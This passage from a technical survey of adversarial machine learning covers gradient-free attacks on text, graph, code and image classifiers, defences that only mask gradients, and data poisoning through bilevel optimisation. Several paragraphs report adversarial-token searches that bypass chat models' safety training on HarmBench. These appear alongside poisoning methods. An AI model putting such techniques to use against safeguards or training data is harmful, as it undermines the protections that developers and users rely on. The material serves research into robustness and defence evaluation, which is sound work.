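The estimate ranks "table" first, although the word makes no sense in the review and barely affects the model. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and replacing one word with another is a large change. "Poor" raises the loss, but it also reverses the meaning, so the classifier would be right to change its label. Of the two words that fit, "solid" works better, although "decent" has the higher estimate. The attacker can find this out only by running the model.

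White-box text attacks therefore usually combine gradients with trial and error. The attacker uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, runs the model with each, and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Gradients can also guide changes to single characters, as in HotFlip (2018). However, *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that such changes often produce misspellings, which readers notice and a spell checker can correct.

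### Substituting words with a genetic algorithm

Without gradients, the attacker needs another way to make the shortlist. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used word meanings. To change a sentence, they take these steps:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close synonyms and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in a public table of word embeddings, and drop any that are too far away.
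3. Use a language model to rank the remaining words by how well they fit the surrounding text, and keep the best four.
4. Query the target model with each of the four, and keep the one that gives the desired label the highest probability.

Ordinary word embeddings place "good" near "bad" because the two words appear in similar contexts. The researchers therefore used embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

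These four steps serve as the mutation in a genetic algorithm much like GenAttack's, but with a population of 60 versions of the text. A version's fitness is the probability of the desired label, and its chance of being selected as a parent is proportional to that fitness. A child takes each word from either parent with equal odds.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "The plot was dull and the acting was weak, although the music was pleasant throughout" a 12% probability of being positive. The neighbours of "dull" might include "drab", "boring", "bland", "tedious" and "blunt". The language-model filter removes "blunt", because people rarely describe a plot that way. Of the other four, "drab" raises the probability most, to 31%. Here is a starting population of four, again with invented numbers.

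| Candidate | Replacement | Probability of "positive" | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | dull → drab | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| B | weak → feeble | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| C | plot → storyline | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| D | pleasant → agreeable | 0.13 | 0.15 |

If the attacker draws A and B as parents, the child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both "drab" and "feeble". Suppose it does, and mutation then changes "plot" to "storyline". The review now reads "The storyline was drab and the acting was feeble, although the music was pleasant throughout". If the classifier gives this a 53% probability of being positive, the attack has succeeded, although a person would still read the review as mostly negative. Three of the 15 words have changed, which is the 20% limit that Alzantot and colleagues set for reviews.

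They attacked 1,000 film reviews and succeeded on 97%, changing 14.7% of the words on average. In one review, they replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". This changed the classifier's label from negative (78.0% confidence) to positive (59.8% confidence). Applying the mutation step greedily, without a population, succeeded on only 52% of reviews. Part of this gap may come from extra queries, since one generation can take about 240 queries (60 versions, with four queries for each mutation), but the paper reports running times instead of query counts.

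The second test was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attack succeeded on 70% of 500 examples, while the greedy version succeeded on none. The attacker could change only the second sentence, which averages nine words, so a 25% limit typically allowed two replacements.

Alzantot and colleagues also asked 20 volunteers to judge the sentiment of 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. The volunteers rated the difference between the altered reviews and the originals at 2.23 on average, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The researchers call this difference small, but it is close to the middle of the scale.

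A newer genetic attack, GAversary, chooses words that suit the context instead of synonyms of the original words. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), it reduced one classifier's accuracy on film reviews from 76.8% to 5.8%. A2T, which uses gradients to decide which words to change, left accuracy at 44.3%. But GAversary needed more queries per review than A2T (92 compared with 16) and changed more of the words (21% compared with 14%).

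Some of the changes were plainly invalid. GAversary turned "the" into "per", A2T turned "Wednesday" into "Thursday", and all the attacks tested swapped proper nouns, such as "Melbourne" for another Australian city. The automatic similarity scores, where 1 means identical, were still 0.83 for GAversary and 0.86 for A2T on the film reviews, so a text can score highly even when a fact in it has changed.

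### Training an attacker

These attacks start a new search for every text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, instead train a network to propose word replacements that work well against a particular target. They start with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, so the network's first proposals fit the context. They then sample replacements, query the target, and adjust the network to favour replacements that lower the target's confidence in the correct label.

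This is reinforcement learning of the same kind as REINFORCE. The researchers compute gradients only for their own network, so they need only the target's scores. They train about 0.6 million of their network's 109.5 million parameters.

The attack drops each token in a sentence in turn to find the three that most affect the target's confidence. It then tries up to 40 proposed replacements at each of these positions and keeps those that lower the confidence most. The targets were BERT classifiers for two sets of inference problems, SNLI and MNLI. MNLI has two test sets, one with the same kinds of text as the training data ("matched") and one with different kinds. The table shows how many examples the target still classified correctly, with the average number of queries in brackets.

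| Attack | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | 2.03% (13) | 0.90% (15) | 0.80% (16) |
| The same attack, untrained | 5.73% (18) | 3.00% (14) | 2.10% (32) |
| TextFooler | 4.00% (60) | 9.60% (78) | 8.3% (86) |
| BERT-ATTACK | 5.73% (16) | 7.90% (19) | 7.00% (24) |
| Four label-only attacks | 1.30% (1,000) | 2.90% (1,000) | 1.70% (1,000) |

The untrained version reduced accuracy to 5.73% or less, so BERT's ordinary suggestions and the greedy search account for most of the drop. On SNLI, RL-ATTACK did slightly worse than the label-only attacks, which used far more queries. On generative models, it did worse than PAIR, another black-box attack, in two of six comparisons. GPT-5.4-mini gave safe responses 92.6% of the time under RL-ATTACK and 77.6% under PAIR, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did so 42.0% and 40.0% of the time, respectively.

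The query counts exclude queries made during training. Chen and colleagues trained against a cheap offline model, but an attacker who had to pay for each query would need to count those too. The attack also has no explicit rule for grammar. In one example, it succeeded by replacing a full stop with the letter "g", which a spell checker might catch.

### Gradient-guided tokens and random tokens

Comparing a gradient-guided search with random tokens is one way to see what gradients contribute. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, adding tokens to the end of film reviews to attack sentiment classifiers built on three language models. They tested ordinary classifiers and classifiers defended with R2D2, which trains a model on adversarial examples. The figures are attack success rates.

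| Model | Random, undefended | Guided, undefended | Random, R2D2 | Guided, R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 97% | 8% | 58% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 98% | 99% | 7% | 35% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 73% | 97% | 5% | 19% |

On two of the three undefended models, random tokens worked almost as well as the gradient-guided search. Against R2D2, the guided search succeeded about four to seven times as often as random tokens. But when He and colleagues defended Qwen-2.5-3B with their own method, random tokens succeeded on 38% of reviews and the guided search on 26%. They suggest that the random tokens exploited a bias towards the label "positive".

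Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, using HarmBench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. Search guided by the exact gradient succeeded on 49.4% of prompts with Qwen2.5-3B and 17.2% with Llama-2-7B, while random tokens succeeded on 5.9% and 8.1%. With a rough prediction in place of the exact gradient, the search did about as well, succeeding on 50.9% and 19.4%. An approximate gradient is enough here because the search uses it only to shortlist tokens, then measures the true loss before choosing one.

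These comparisons don't isolate the gradient's contribution. Ciosek and colleagues drew one random string per prompt and never used the loss to improve it, so their guided search benefited from trial and error as well as gradients. He and colleagues sampled repeatedly, but random sampling doesn't build on its best results. A genetic or greedy search with the same number of queries would be a stronger baseline, and beating random tokens doesn't show that gradients would beat such a search.

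Dong and colleagues describe evolutionary search as a practical, gradient-free way to bypass the safety training of chat models, but call for more controlled comparisons with other black-box methods.

### Adding and removing edges

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph using their features and connections. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the labels might be the papers' subjects. An attacker can make the classifier misclassify nodes by adding or removing edges.

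*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) caps the number of changes at a fixed share of the edges that touch the nodes under attack. An optional second rule limits how much any node's number of edges can grow, for example by half at most. Without this rule, an attacker might give an obscure paper hundreds of new citations, which would be easy to notice.

An edge in a graph is either present or absent, but gradient attacks treat it as a number between 0 and 1 and measure the effect of a tiny change. That effect can have the opposite sign to the effect of adding or removing the whole edge. Two changes that each lower the loss alone can raise it when combined. A full gradient can also take too much memory, because it needs an entry for every possible edge, even if few of them exist. A graph with 20,000 nodes has about 200 million possible edges.

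EvA evolves lists of edges to change, so a candidate with 500 changes needs only 500 entries. In crossover, the attacker cuts two lists at a random point and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. In mutation, they replace some edges with others that touch a node the model still classifies correctly. The length of the list limits the total number of changes, but not the number at each node.

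A gradient-free attacker can also minimise accuracy directly. Gradient attacks have to use a substitute such as cross-entropy, because accuracy changes in jumps. Suppose one edge change lowers the correct class's probability from 0.20 to 0.02 at a node that the model already misclassifies, and another lowers it from 0.55 to 0.45 at a node with two possible classes. The first change raises cross-entropy by 2.30 and the second by only 0.20, but only the second causes a new error.

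Accuracy depends only on labels, so in principle EvA works with label-only access. Accuracy over hundreds of nodes can fall one node at a time, which gives the search a gradual signal that the label of a single image does not provide. The search loses this signal if the attacker targets just one node.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that EvA reduced accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack. EvA also kept improving with a larger population and more iterations, whereas PRBCD, the leading gradient method, gained little from extra computation. An earlier genetic attack had done worse than gradient methods, and the researchers attribute this to its loss function and mutations. EvA must evaluate the model once for each candidate. The researchers could evaluate a whole population in one pass on their own hardware, but a remote service might charge for every candidate.

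### Programs that must still run

Models of code perform tasks such as summarising a program or detecting whether two programs do the same job. An attacker who edits the code has to preserve what it does, because otherwise a different output from the model may be correct. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019), the attacker renames variables or adds code that has no effect. Both edits can be made safely without analysing the program's behaviour. Reordering statements is safe only if none of them depends on the order.

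Even renaming a variable can change what a program does. In the line `total = price + tax`, the attacker can safely rename `tax` to `fee` if they do so everywhere the variable appears, but renaming it to `price` would produce `total = price + price`, which calculates something else. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) avoids this by allowing only names that the program doesn't already contain.

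For programs, the search is much like word substitution in text. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) first replaces names greedily and, if that fails, runs a genetic algorithm that starts from the best substitutes found so far. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) also starts by renaming greedily, but allows a limited run of changes that don't help so that the search can escape a dead end.

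*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) reports that renaming one identifier is often enough for an attack to succeed, but that success depends heavily on where the identifier appears. In attacks on a code summariser, changing identifiers in method statements succeeded in 88.81% of cases, compared with 27.12% for throw statements, which signal errors.

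An attacker who has only a compiled program can't rely on renaming variables in the source. AIMED, a genetic attack on malware detectors described by Dong and colleagues, therefore runs altered files in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to check that they still work. The search then requires sandbox runs as well as queries to the detector, and a file that runs successfully may still behave differently from the original under some conditions.

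## What does an attacker lose and gain by giving up gradients?

The main disadvantage of giving up gradients is that the attack needs many more queries. With white-box access, ten steps of PGD on a CIFAR-10 image take ten forward and ten backward passes. An attacker who must estimate each of the 3,072 gradient entries by finite differences needs about 30,720 queries for the same ten steps, and Royer used this calculation to set the query limit in his test of direct search. The advantage is that the attacker can target systems whose gradients are missing, zero or misleading.

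### The price of each dimension

*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) works out how much slower optimisation must be without gradients. It assumes the function to be minimised is convex, meaning a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Such a function is shaped like a bowl, so a search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The paper also assumes the function is an average over random data, and that each iteration uses one random sample.

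If the method gets the gradient for each sample, its error after k iterations is roughly

RG / √k

Here the error is the gap between the value reached and the lowest possible value, R is the size of the search region, and G limits the length of the gradient. With two-point feedback, the method gets only the function's values at two points for each sample. The error is then roughly

RG√d / √k

where d is the number of variables. Because the error shrinks with the square root of k, a factor of √d in the error becomes a factor of d in the number of iterations. If a gradient method needs 100 iterations, a two-point method with 3,072 variables needs around 307,200.

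An attacker can take fewer iterations by measuring more directions in each, but the total number of queries stays about the same. With m random directions, the factor √d falls to about √(1 + d/m). Using d directions therefore makes the attack converge nearly as fast per iteration as a gradient method, but each iteration takes about d queries.

Duchi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can beat the two-point rate by more than a constant factor across this class of problems. The proof needs only linear functions, the simplest convex ones. For convex functions with kinks, their method is slower by a further factor of about √log d. *An Optimal Algorithm for Bandit and Zero-Order Convex Optimization with Two-Point Feedback* (Shamir, 2017) removes that factor with a simpler algorithm.

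If both values come from the same random sample, the sample's noise largely cancels when the method subtracts one from the other. With only one value per sample, the number of iterations can grow with d² instead of d. An attacker faces a similar problem if the target adds fresh noise to every answer.

A neural network's loss isn't convex, so these results don't apply to it directly. The bounds Royer gives for smooth functions don't require convexity, and they also grow with the number of variables. However, they guarantee only that the search reaches a point where the gradient is small, and the model may still give the correct label there.

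### Why attacks on images do better

On Inception-v3, the targeted attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries, and Square Attack averaged 197 in untargeted attacks. Both are far below the roughly 2.7 million pairs of queries that ten gradient steps would take if the number of queries grew in proportion to the input dimension d.

This is partly because the attacker doesn't need the best possible perturbation. The bounds describe how quickly a method approaches the optimum, but an attack can stop as soon as the label changes, and the usual budgets allow much larger changes than that requires. In the ZOO paper, a white-box attack on ImageNet fooled the model with an average L2 change of 0.37. An L-infinity budget of 0.05 allows an L2 change of up to 25.9 on an image of that size, 70 times that average.

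If the loss were linear, a change of the full length would succeed even if its cosine with the gradient were only 0.014. An attacker could estimate the gradient that accurately with fewer than 100 random directions. This is only a rough calculation, because the real loss curves over such distances and a targeted attack needs a larger change.

The structure of images also helps the attacker. The lower bound has to cover functions whose gradients can point in any direction, but an attacker can perturb an image in tiles, which cuts the number of variables about a hundredfold and reduces the part of the number of queries that depends on d.

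Most classifiers also return the same scores every time for the same image. But the lower bound assumes random samples, so a method has to keep measuring to average out the noise. Without noise, an attacker could compute the gradient of a linear function exactly from d + 1 queries and would never need to measure it again.

These advantages shrink when the budget is small or the model resists attack, because the attacker then needs a more accurate direction.

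### How rounding hides a gradient

Gradient masking can let a gradient-free attack succeed where a white-box attack fails. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before the image reaches the network. One pixel has the value 0.52, which rounds to 0.5, and the loss is four times the rounded value, or 2.0. An attacker can try to measure the slope of the loss in three ways.

| Method | Calculation | Slope |
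|---|---|---|
| Exact derivative | The loss is flat from 0.45 to 0.55 | 0 |
| Central difference, h = 0.0001 | (2.0 − 2.0) / 0.0002 | 0 |
| Central difference, h = 0.05 | (2.4 − 2.0) / 0.1 | 4 |

The derivative of the rounding step is zero for almost every value, so PGD gets a zero gradient and leaves the image unchanged. A gradient-free attack with a tiny probe, such as the 0.0001 that ZOO uses, fails for the same reason. With a probe of 0.05, the two test values are 0.1 apart and fall on opposite sides of a rounding threshold, so the attacker recovers the slope of the network behind the rounding. Square Attack avoids the problem under the same budget because it moves pixel values by the full 0.05.

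The rounding provides little protection. With a budget of 0.05, the attacker can still choose between two rounded values for nearly every pixel, and the network responds to those values as it did before.

### Defences that only hid their gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The designers of all nine had argued, but not proved, that their defences withstood white-box attacks. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that a defence causes by design.

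The paper identifies three causes. A defence can include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It can change the image or the network at random, so that a single gradient is a poor guide to the model's average behaviour. Or it can pass the image through a long chain of repeated computations, which makes the gradient extremely large or close to zero.

Athalye and colleagues mostly repaired the gradients instead of doing without them. For steps with no useful derivative, they developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model forwards, including the rounding, but replaces the rounding with a smooth function when computing derivatives. The simplest replacement returns its input unchanged, so its derivative is 1. In the rounding example, this gives the correct slope of 4.

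The forward pass has to stay exact. Using the smooth replacement in both the forward and backward passes made the attack useless against one defence and many times weaker against another. For random defences, the researchers averaged gradients over many random draws. For long computations, they rewrote the problem in new variables that avoid the unstable part.

These attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven defences, and to 5% and 9% for two others. The seventh, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55% accuracy, although the researchers say that its underlying principle offers no protection and that only imperfections in practice stopped their best attack. The figures exclude adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples with the correct labels), which some designers had combined with their defence.

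Both defences that did not obfuscate gradients were forms of adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, and the other kept 15% with a budget of 0.015.

If part of a model breaks the gradient, an attacker with the weights can still avoid gradient-free search, but they have to work out which part is responsible and find a suitable replacement. A gradient-free attack doesn't require this analysis, so it is a convenient check on a white-box test.

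### Signs of masking and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
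- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Each of these results suggests that the white-box attack isn't working properly. For example, an attacker with the weights can ignore them and run the black-box attack, so white-box access should never make the best available attack worse. As expected, white-box attacks lowered the accuracy of the model by Mądry and colleagues further than transfer attacks did.

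The absence of these signs proves much less. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, note that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network. They argue that the five signs don't cover every case, so a defence can show none of them even when most of its apparent robustness comes from masking. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

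AutoAttack combines Square Attack with gradient-based attacks so that, if masking stops the gradient-based ones, the model still has to withstand an attack that doesn't use gradients. Square Attack is a serious test, since Mahmood and Rathbun describe its success rate on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as similar to that of PGD.

Such checks were still needed after 2018. In a March 2026 talk, Royer cites a 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues that circumvented 13 more published defences, and he calls the contest between attacks and defences a "never-ending game of cat and mouse". For standardised tests of defences, he points to RobustBench, a 2021 benchmark from which he also took the target for his own experiments. But even a standard set of attacks can miss one that breaks a defence, and showing that the defence is secure would require ruling out every possible attack.

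### Five attacks on the same networks

The choice of gradient-free attack also affects how robust a model appears to be. *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* compares BOBYQA, GenAttack, Parsimonious, Square Attack and Frank-Wolfe under the same conditions. Frank-Wolfe estimates the gradient from random directions and uses momentum to carry over information from earlier steps.

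The researchers took ten correctly classified CIFAR-10 images from each of the ten classes. They attacked each image once for each of the nine wrong labels, which made 900 targeted attacks per method and budget. The targets were two ResNet-50 models, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. The researchers also ran a smaller test on ImageNet, with 160 or 200 attacks per setting. The table gives success rates for the three strongest methods, with L-infinity budgets on a scale where 1 is the full range from black to white.

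| Data and training | Budget | Queries | Square | Parsimonious | BOBYQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.05 | 1,000 | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.005 | 3,000 | 20% | about 13% | about 13% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.05 | 3,000 | 25% | 29% | 23% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 0.1 | 15,000 | 7% | 33% | 24% |

Square Attack performed best on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at both budgets in the table, and Parsimonious performed best on the adversarially trained networks. BOBYQA became more competitive as the budget shrank. At the smallest ImageNet budget, its final success rate was 1.42 times that of Square Attack. This makes sense because BOBYQA fits a linear function to the loss, and such a fit is more accurate over short distances.

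Frank-Wolfe did about as well as these three only on CIFAR-10 at very small budgets. On the ordinary ImageNet network with a budget of 0.05, Square Attack's success rate was 1.66 times Frank-Wolfe's. GenAttack came last in almost every test, even though it had needed far fewer queries than ZOO.

Parsimonious's four-point lead on CIFAR-10 is not very reliable, because the 900 attacks used only 100 different images. Its lead over Square Attack on ImageNet is much larger. Parsimonious succeeded in a third of its attempts there, but a developer who had tested that network only with Square Attack would have seen 93% of the attacks fail.

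In another test, attacks could change only the 1,000 pixels with the most local contrast. On CIFAR-10, BOBYQA overtook the other two methods at small budgets. On ImageNet, none of the three succeeded on any image within 15,000 queries.

*A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples* had reported that BOBYQA did best both at small budgets and against adversarially trained networks. But in the later, broader comparison by the same researchers, Parsimonious did better against adversarially trained networks.

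### Comparisons between unequal attackers

Many published rankings compare attacks under unequal conditions. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that researchers often compare a new attack with older ones that use less information, then attribute the whole improvement to the new algorithm.

ODS-RGF, for example, uses the gradients of surrogate models to choose its probe directions. Its designers compared it with Square Attack, which uses no surrogate. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in a simple way. They ran a transfer attack first, then used Square Attack only on the images for which the transfer had failed. They call this Hybrid-Square.

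| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Four | 100% | 117 |

In the original comparison, ODS-RGF appears to cut queries almost in half. With equal access, it needs more than ten times as many queries as Hybrid-Square, the simple combination. Hybrid-Square's average is so low that most images probably needed no search. If the remaining images were about as hard as the rest, the transfer attack had already succeeded on roughly 95% of images. Combining transfer with queries was also a known idea before ODS-RGF appeared.

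A missing baseline can also come from a more restricted setting. An attacker can always ignore scores, so an attack that uses them should at least match the best label-only attack. Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for services that return scores for just the top few classes, the version of natural evolution strategies by Ilyas and colleagues. Suya's group adapted Square Attack to this setting and tested both in targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, using only the top class's score. The adapted Square Attack did much better, but a label-only attack called SignFlip beat it for most of the test.

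The ranking of attacks can also depend on whether they are compared by number of queries or by computing time. In label-only attacks on Inception-v3, Suya and colleagues found that Bayesian optimisation succeeded more often than RayS for the same small number of queries. RayS did much better for the same computing time because it needs very little calculation between queries. The paper that introduced the Bayesian attack had not compared it with RayS, which was published at the same conference a year earlier. When the model returned all its scores, Square Attack did better than Bayesian optimisation on both measures.

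Researchers usually fix the number of optimisation steps a transfer attack runs on the surrogate, although an attacker has no reason to stop at an arbitrary number. Suya and colleagues raised the success rate of MIDI-FGSM, a targeted attack, from under 20% to nearly 80% just by running it for longer. The longer run still took less time than the usual 40 steps of Admix-FGSM, a competing attack.

However, it is hard for the attacker to know when to stop. The attack fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but its success on the target kept rising for much longer. Against an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogates continued to rise.

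Easy tests hide differences between attacks. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, Square Attack succeeded on about 35% of images with its first query. It had only added random noise and had received no feedback, so the search did not produce those successes. Against an adversarially trained model, the best and worst transfer attacks differed by about 30 percentage points. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend including targeted attacks, small budgets and adversarially trained models in every comparison.

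RobustBench doesn't settle these questions, because it is a benchmark for defences and not a ranking of black-box attacks with equal access.

### White-box, transfer, query and hybrid attacks

Hybrid attacks, such as Hybrid-Square, combine a surrogate model with queries to the target. The table compares them with the three other families and gives query counts per adversarial image.

| | White-box | Transfer | Query | Hybrid |
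|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights of the target | A surrogate, or data to train one | Scores or labels from the target | A surrogate, plus scores or labels |
| Queries to the target | None, if the attacker has a copy | One to submit the image, plus any used to train the surrogate | From a few to millions | Often far fewer than a pure query attack |
| Computation | A forward and a backward pass per step | Possibly heavy, for training surrogates and long optimisation | Usually light, but heavy for Bayesian optimisation | The surrogate's cost plus that of the search |
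| Differentiability | The target needs usable gradients or a smooth replacement | Only the surrogate needs them | Not needed, if the changes are large enough to affect the output | Usually only the surrogate needs them |
| Common failures | Masked gradients and poor local optima | The two models have different boundaries, especially in targeted attacks | Query limits, detection, noisy answers and too many variables | A misleading surrogate wastes queries |

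Suya and colleagues cite evidence that transfer attacks do much worse when the surrogate's training data has little in common with the target's. Most transfer research assumes that the two are closely matched, but an attacker on a commercial service seldom knows what data its owner used.

According to Suya and colleagues, query attacks that estimate a gradient do better when the attacker wants the smallest possible change to an image. Those that search without an estimate tend to do better when the budget is fixed, particularly under the L-infinity norm.

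## Why is poisoning harder than evasion without gradients?

Poisoning is harder because measuring each candidate exactly takes a training run, whereas in evasion the model stays the same throughout the search. A gradient-free search may need thousands of these measurements. An attacker with gradients can avoid most of the training runs, so working without gradients adds much more computation in poisoning than in evasion.

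### Training inside the attack

Let p be the poison, meaning the samples the attacker adds or the changes they make to existing ones, and let θ be the model's weights. The attacker's bilevel problem is

maximise A(θ*(p)) over p, where θ*(p) minimises L(θ, p) over θ

Here L(θ, p) is the training loss on the poisoned data, θ*(p) is the victim's trained weights, and A measures how well the attack works on the resulting model. To make the model worse overall, the attacker can set A to the loss on clean validation data. To make it misclassify one photograph, they minimise the loss on that photograph for a wrong label of their choice. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the attacker and the victim are then minimising different losses. The poisoning rate and the perturbation budget limit the choice of p.

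In a small example, a model has a single weight, which it predicts for every input. If the victim trains it on the values 1, 2 and 3 with squared error as the loss, the best weight is their mean, 2. If an attacker adds a fourth value p between 0 and 10, the trained weight becomes θ*(p) = (6 + p)/4. To maximise the squared error on a clean validation value of 2, the attacker chooses p = 10, which moves the weight to 4 and raises the error from 0 to 4.

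That takes one line of algebra because the trained weight has a formula. A neural network's trained weights have no such formula, so the attacker has to train the network to find θ*(p).

### The cost of one trial

Suppose a query to a trained model takes 10 milliseconds and a training run takes ten minutes. An evasion attacker can make 5,000 queries in 50 seconds. A poisoning attacker who tests 5,000 candidates by training a model on each needs about 35 days. Ten minutes is also a short training run, and a large network can take days to train. Using 100 machines in parallel would cut the wait to about eight hours, but the attacker would still pay for 35 days of computing. They also couldn't use a method such as SimBA or Square Attack in the usual way while testing candidates in parallel, because each proposal in those attacks depends on the result of the one before.

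The poison usually has far more variables than a single adversarial image. An attacker who can alter 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images controls 500 images, or about 1.5 million pixel values. Measuring one full gradient by central differences would take about 3.1 million training runs, or 58 years at ten minutes per run. Estimating the gradient from random directions takes fewer runs, but an estimate from 50 directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.006 with the true gradient.

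Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, dismiss black-box optimisation of the bilevel problem as too computationally demanding. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives the same difficulty as the reason attackers turned to heuristics, which don't try to solve the bilevel problem.

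### Noise between training runs

Two training runs on identical data produce different networks because training starts from random weights, goes through the samples in a random order and often crops or flips the images at random. The training loss has many minima, and these random choices help determine which one a run approaches. Each run therefore gives the attacker a sample from a range of possible models rather than a single θ*(p) to measure.

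In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) assume that the attacker knows neither the victim's initial weights nor the order of the data. They therefore tested each poison on eight newly initialised models and averaged the results over ten attacks with different targets. In one setting, the average success rate was 32.5% with a standard error of 12.3 percentage points, even after 80 training runs. Part of that uncertainty comes from differences between the targets, but results also varied between runs on the same data. When the researchers uploaded one poisoned dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models on its customers' data, only one of five runs gave the target the attackers' label as its top prediction.

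This noise makes it hard to tell which of two poisons is better. Suppose one works in 50% of training runs and another in 60%. With eight runs for each, the standard error of the difference is about 25 percentage points, so the worse poison will often look at least as good. The attacker needs about 200 runs for each poison before the true gap equals two standard errors. Estimating a gradient by finite differences is harder still, because it means comparing two almost identical poisons.

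The attacker can reduce the noise by measuring a loss instead of counting successes, or by using the same random seed for both runs, but a poison tuned to one seed may not work on a victim who uses another. Even eight runs per candidate would increase the time for 5,000 candidates from 35 days to 278.

### Differentiating through training

An attacker who can compute gradients can learn from one training run how to change every value in the poison. By the chain rule,

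dA/dp = (dθ*/dp) · (dA/dθ)

The second factor is an ordinary gradient of a loss with respect to the weights. The first measures how the trained weights respond to the poison, and it is much harder to compute. In the one-weight example, the first factor is 1/4. If p is 6, the trained weight is 3 and dA/dθ is 2, so dA/dp is 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 and the attacker should increase p.

Early attacks on simple models used the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero at the trained weights. In the example, this condition is 4θ − 6 − p = 0, and differentiating it gives dθ/dp = 1/4. With many weights, the 4 becomes a matrix of second derivatives, which the attacker has to invert. For a network with 450,000 weights, that matrix has about 200 billion entries. Attackers can avoid storing it, but the method still requires training to get very close to a minimum, and people usually stop training neural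 networks well before that.

Muñoz-González and colleagues removed this requirement with back-gradient optimisation, which treats training as a fixed number of gradient descent steps and differentiates through them. Suppose training in the example starts at θ = 0, and each step moves θ halfway to the mean. With p = 6, three steps bring θ to 2.625 instead of 3, and its derivative with respect to p is 0.219 instead of 0.25. A short training run therefore gives the attacker a gradient that is slightly too small but still useful.

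Ordinary backpropagation through training requires storing the weights after every step. An attacker can avoid this by starting from the final weights and reversing the updates one at a time to recompute the earlier weights. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of training steps.

They used between 60 and 200 steps. In a spam-filtering test, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and that of a small neural network to 25%. On handwritten digits, poisoning less than 6% of the data almost doubled the error of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.

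When the attack added ten poisoned images to 1,000 training images of three digits, the error of a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights did not rise significantly. Under the same conditions, the error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3%. A usable gradient therefore doesn't guarantee a strong attack, though ten images are too few to show that deep networks are hard to poison.

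Researchers have since differentiated through much longer training runs. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes an algorithm that computes exact gradients through thousands of training steps for models with billions of parameters, and applies its approach to poisoning that lowers accuracy. Other recent studies still use small victim models. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) poisons logistic regression and small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) poisons a regression model with 100 training points.

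### Gradient matching in Witches' Brew

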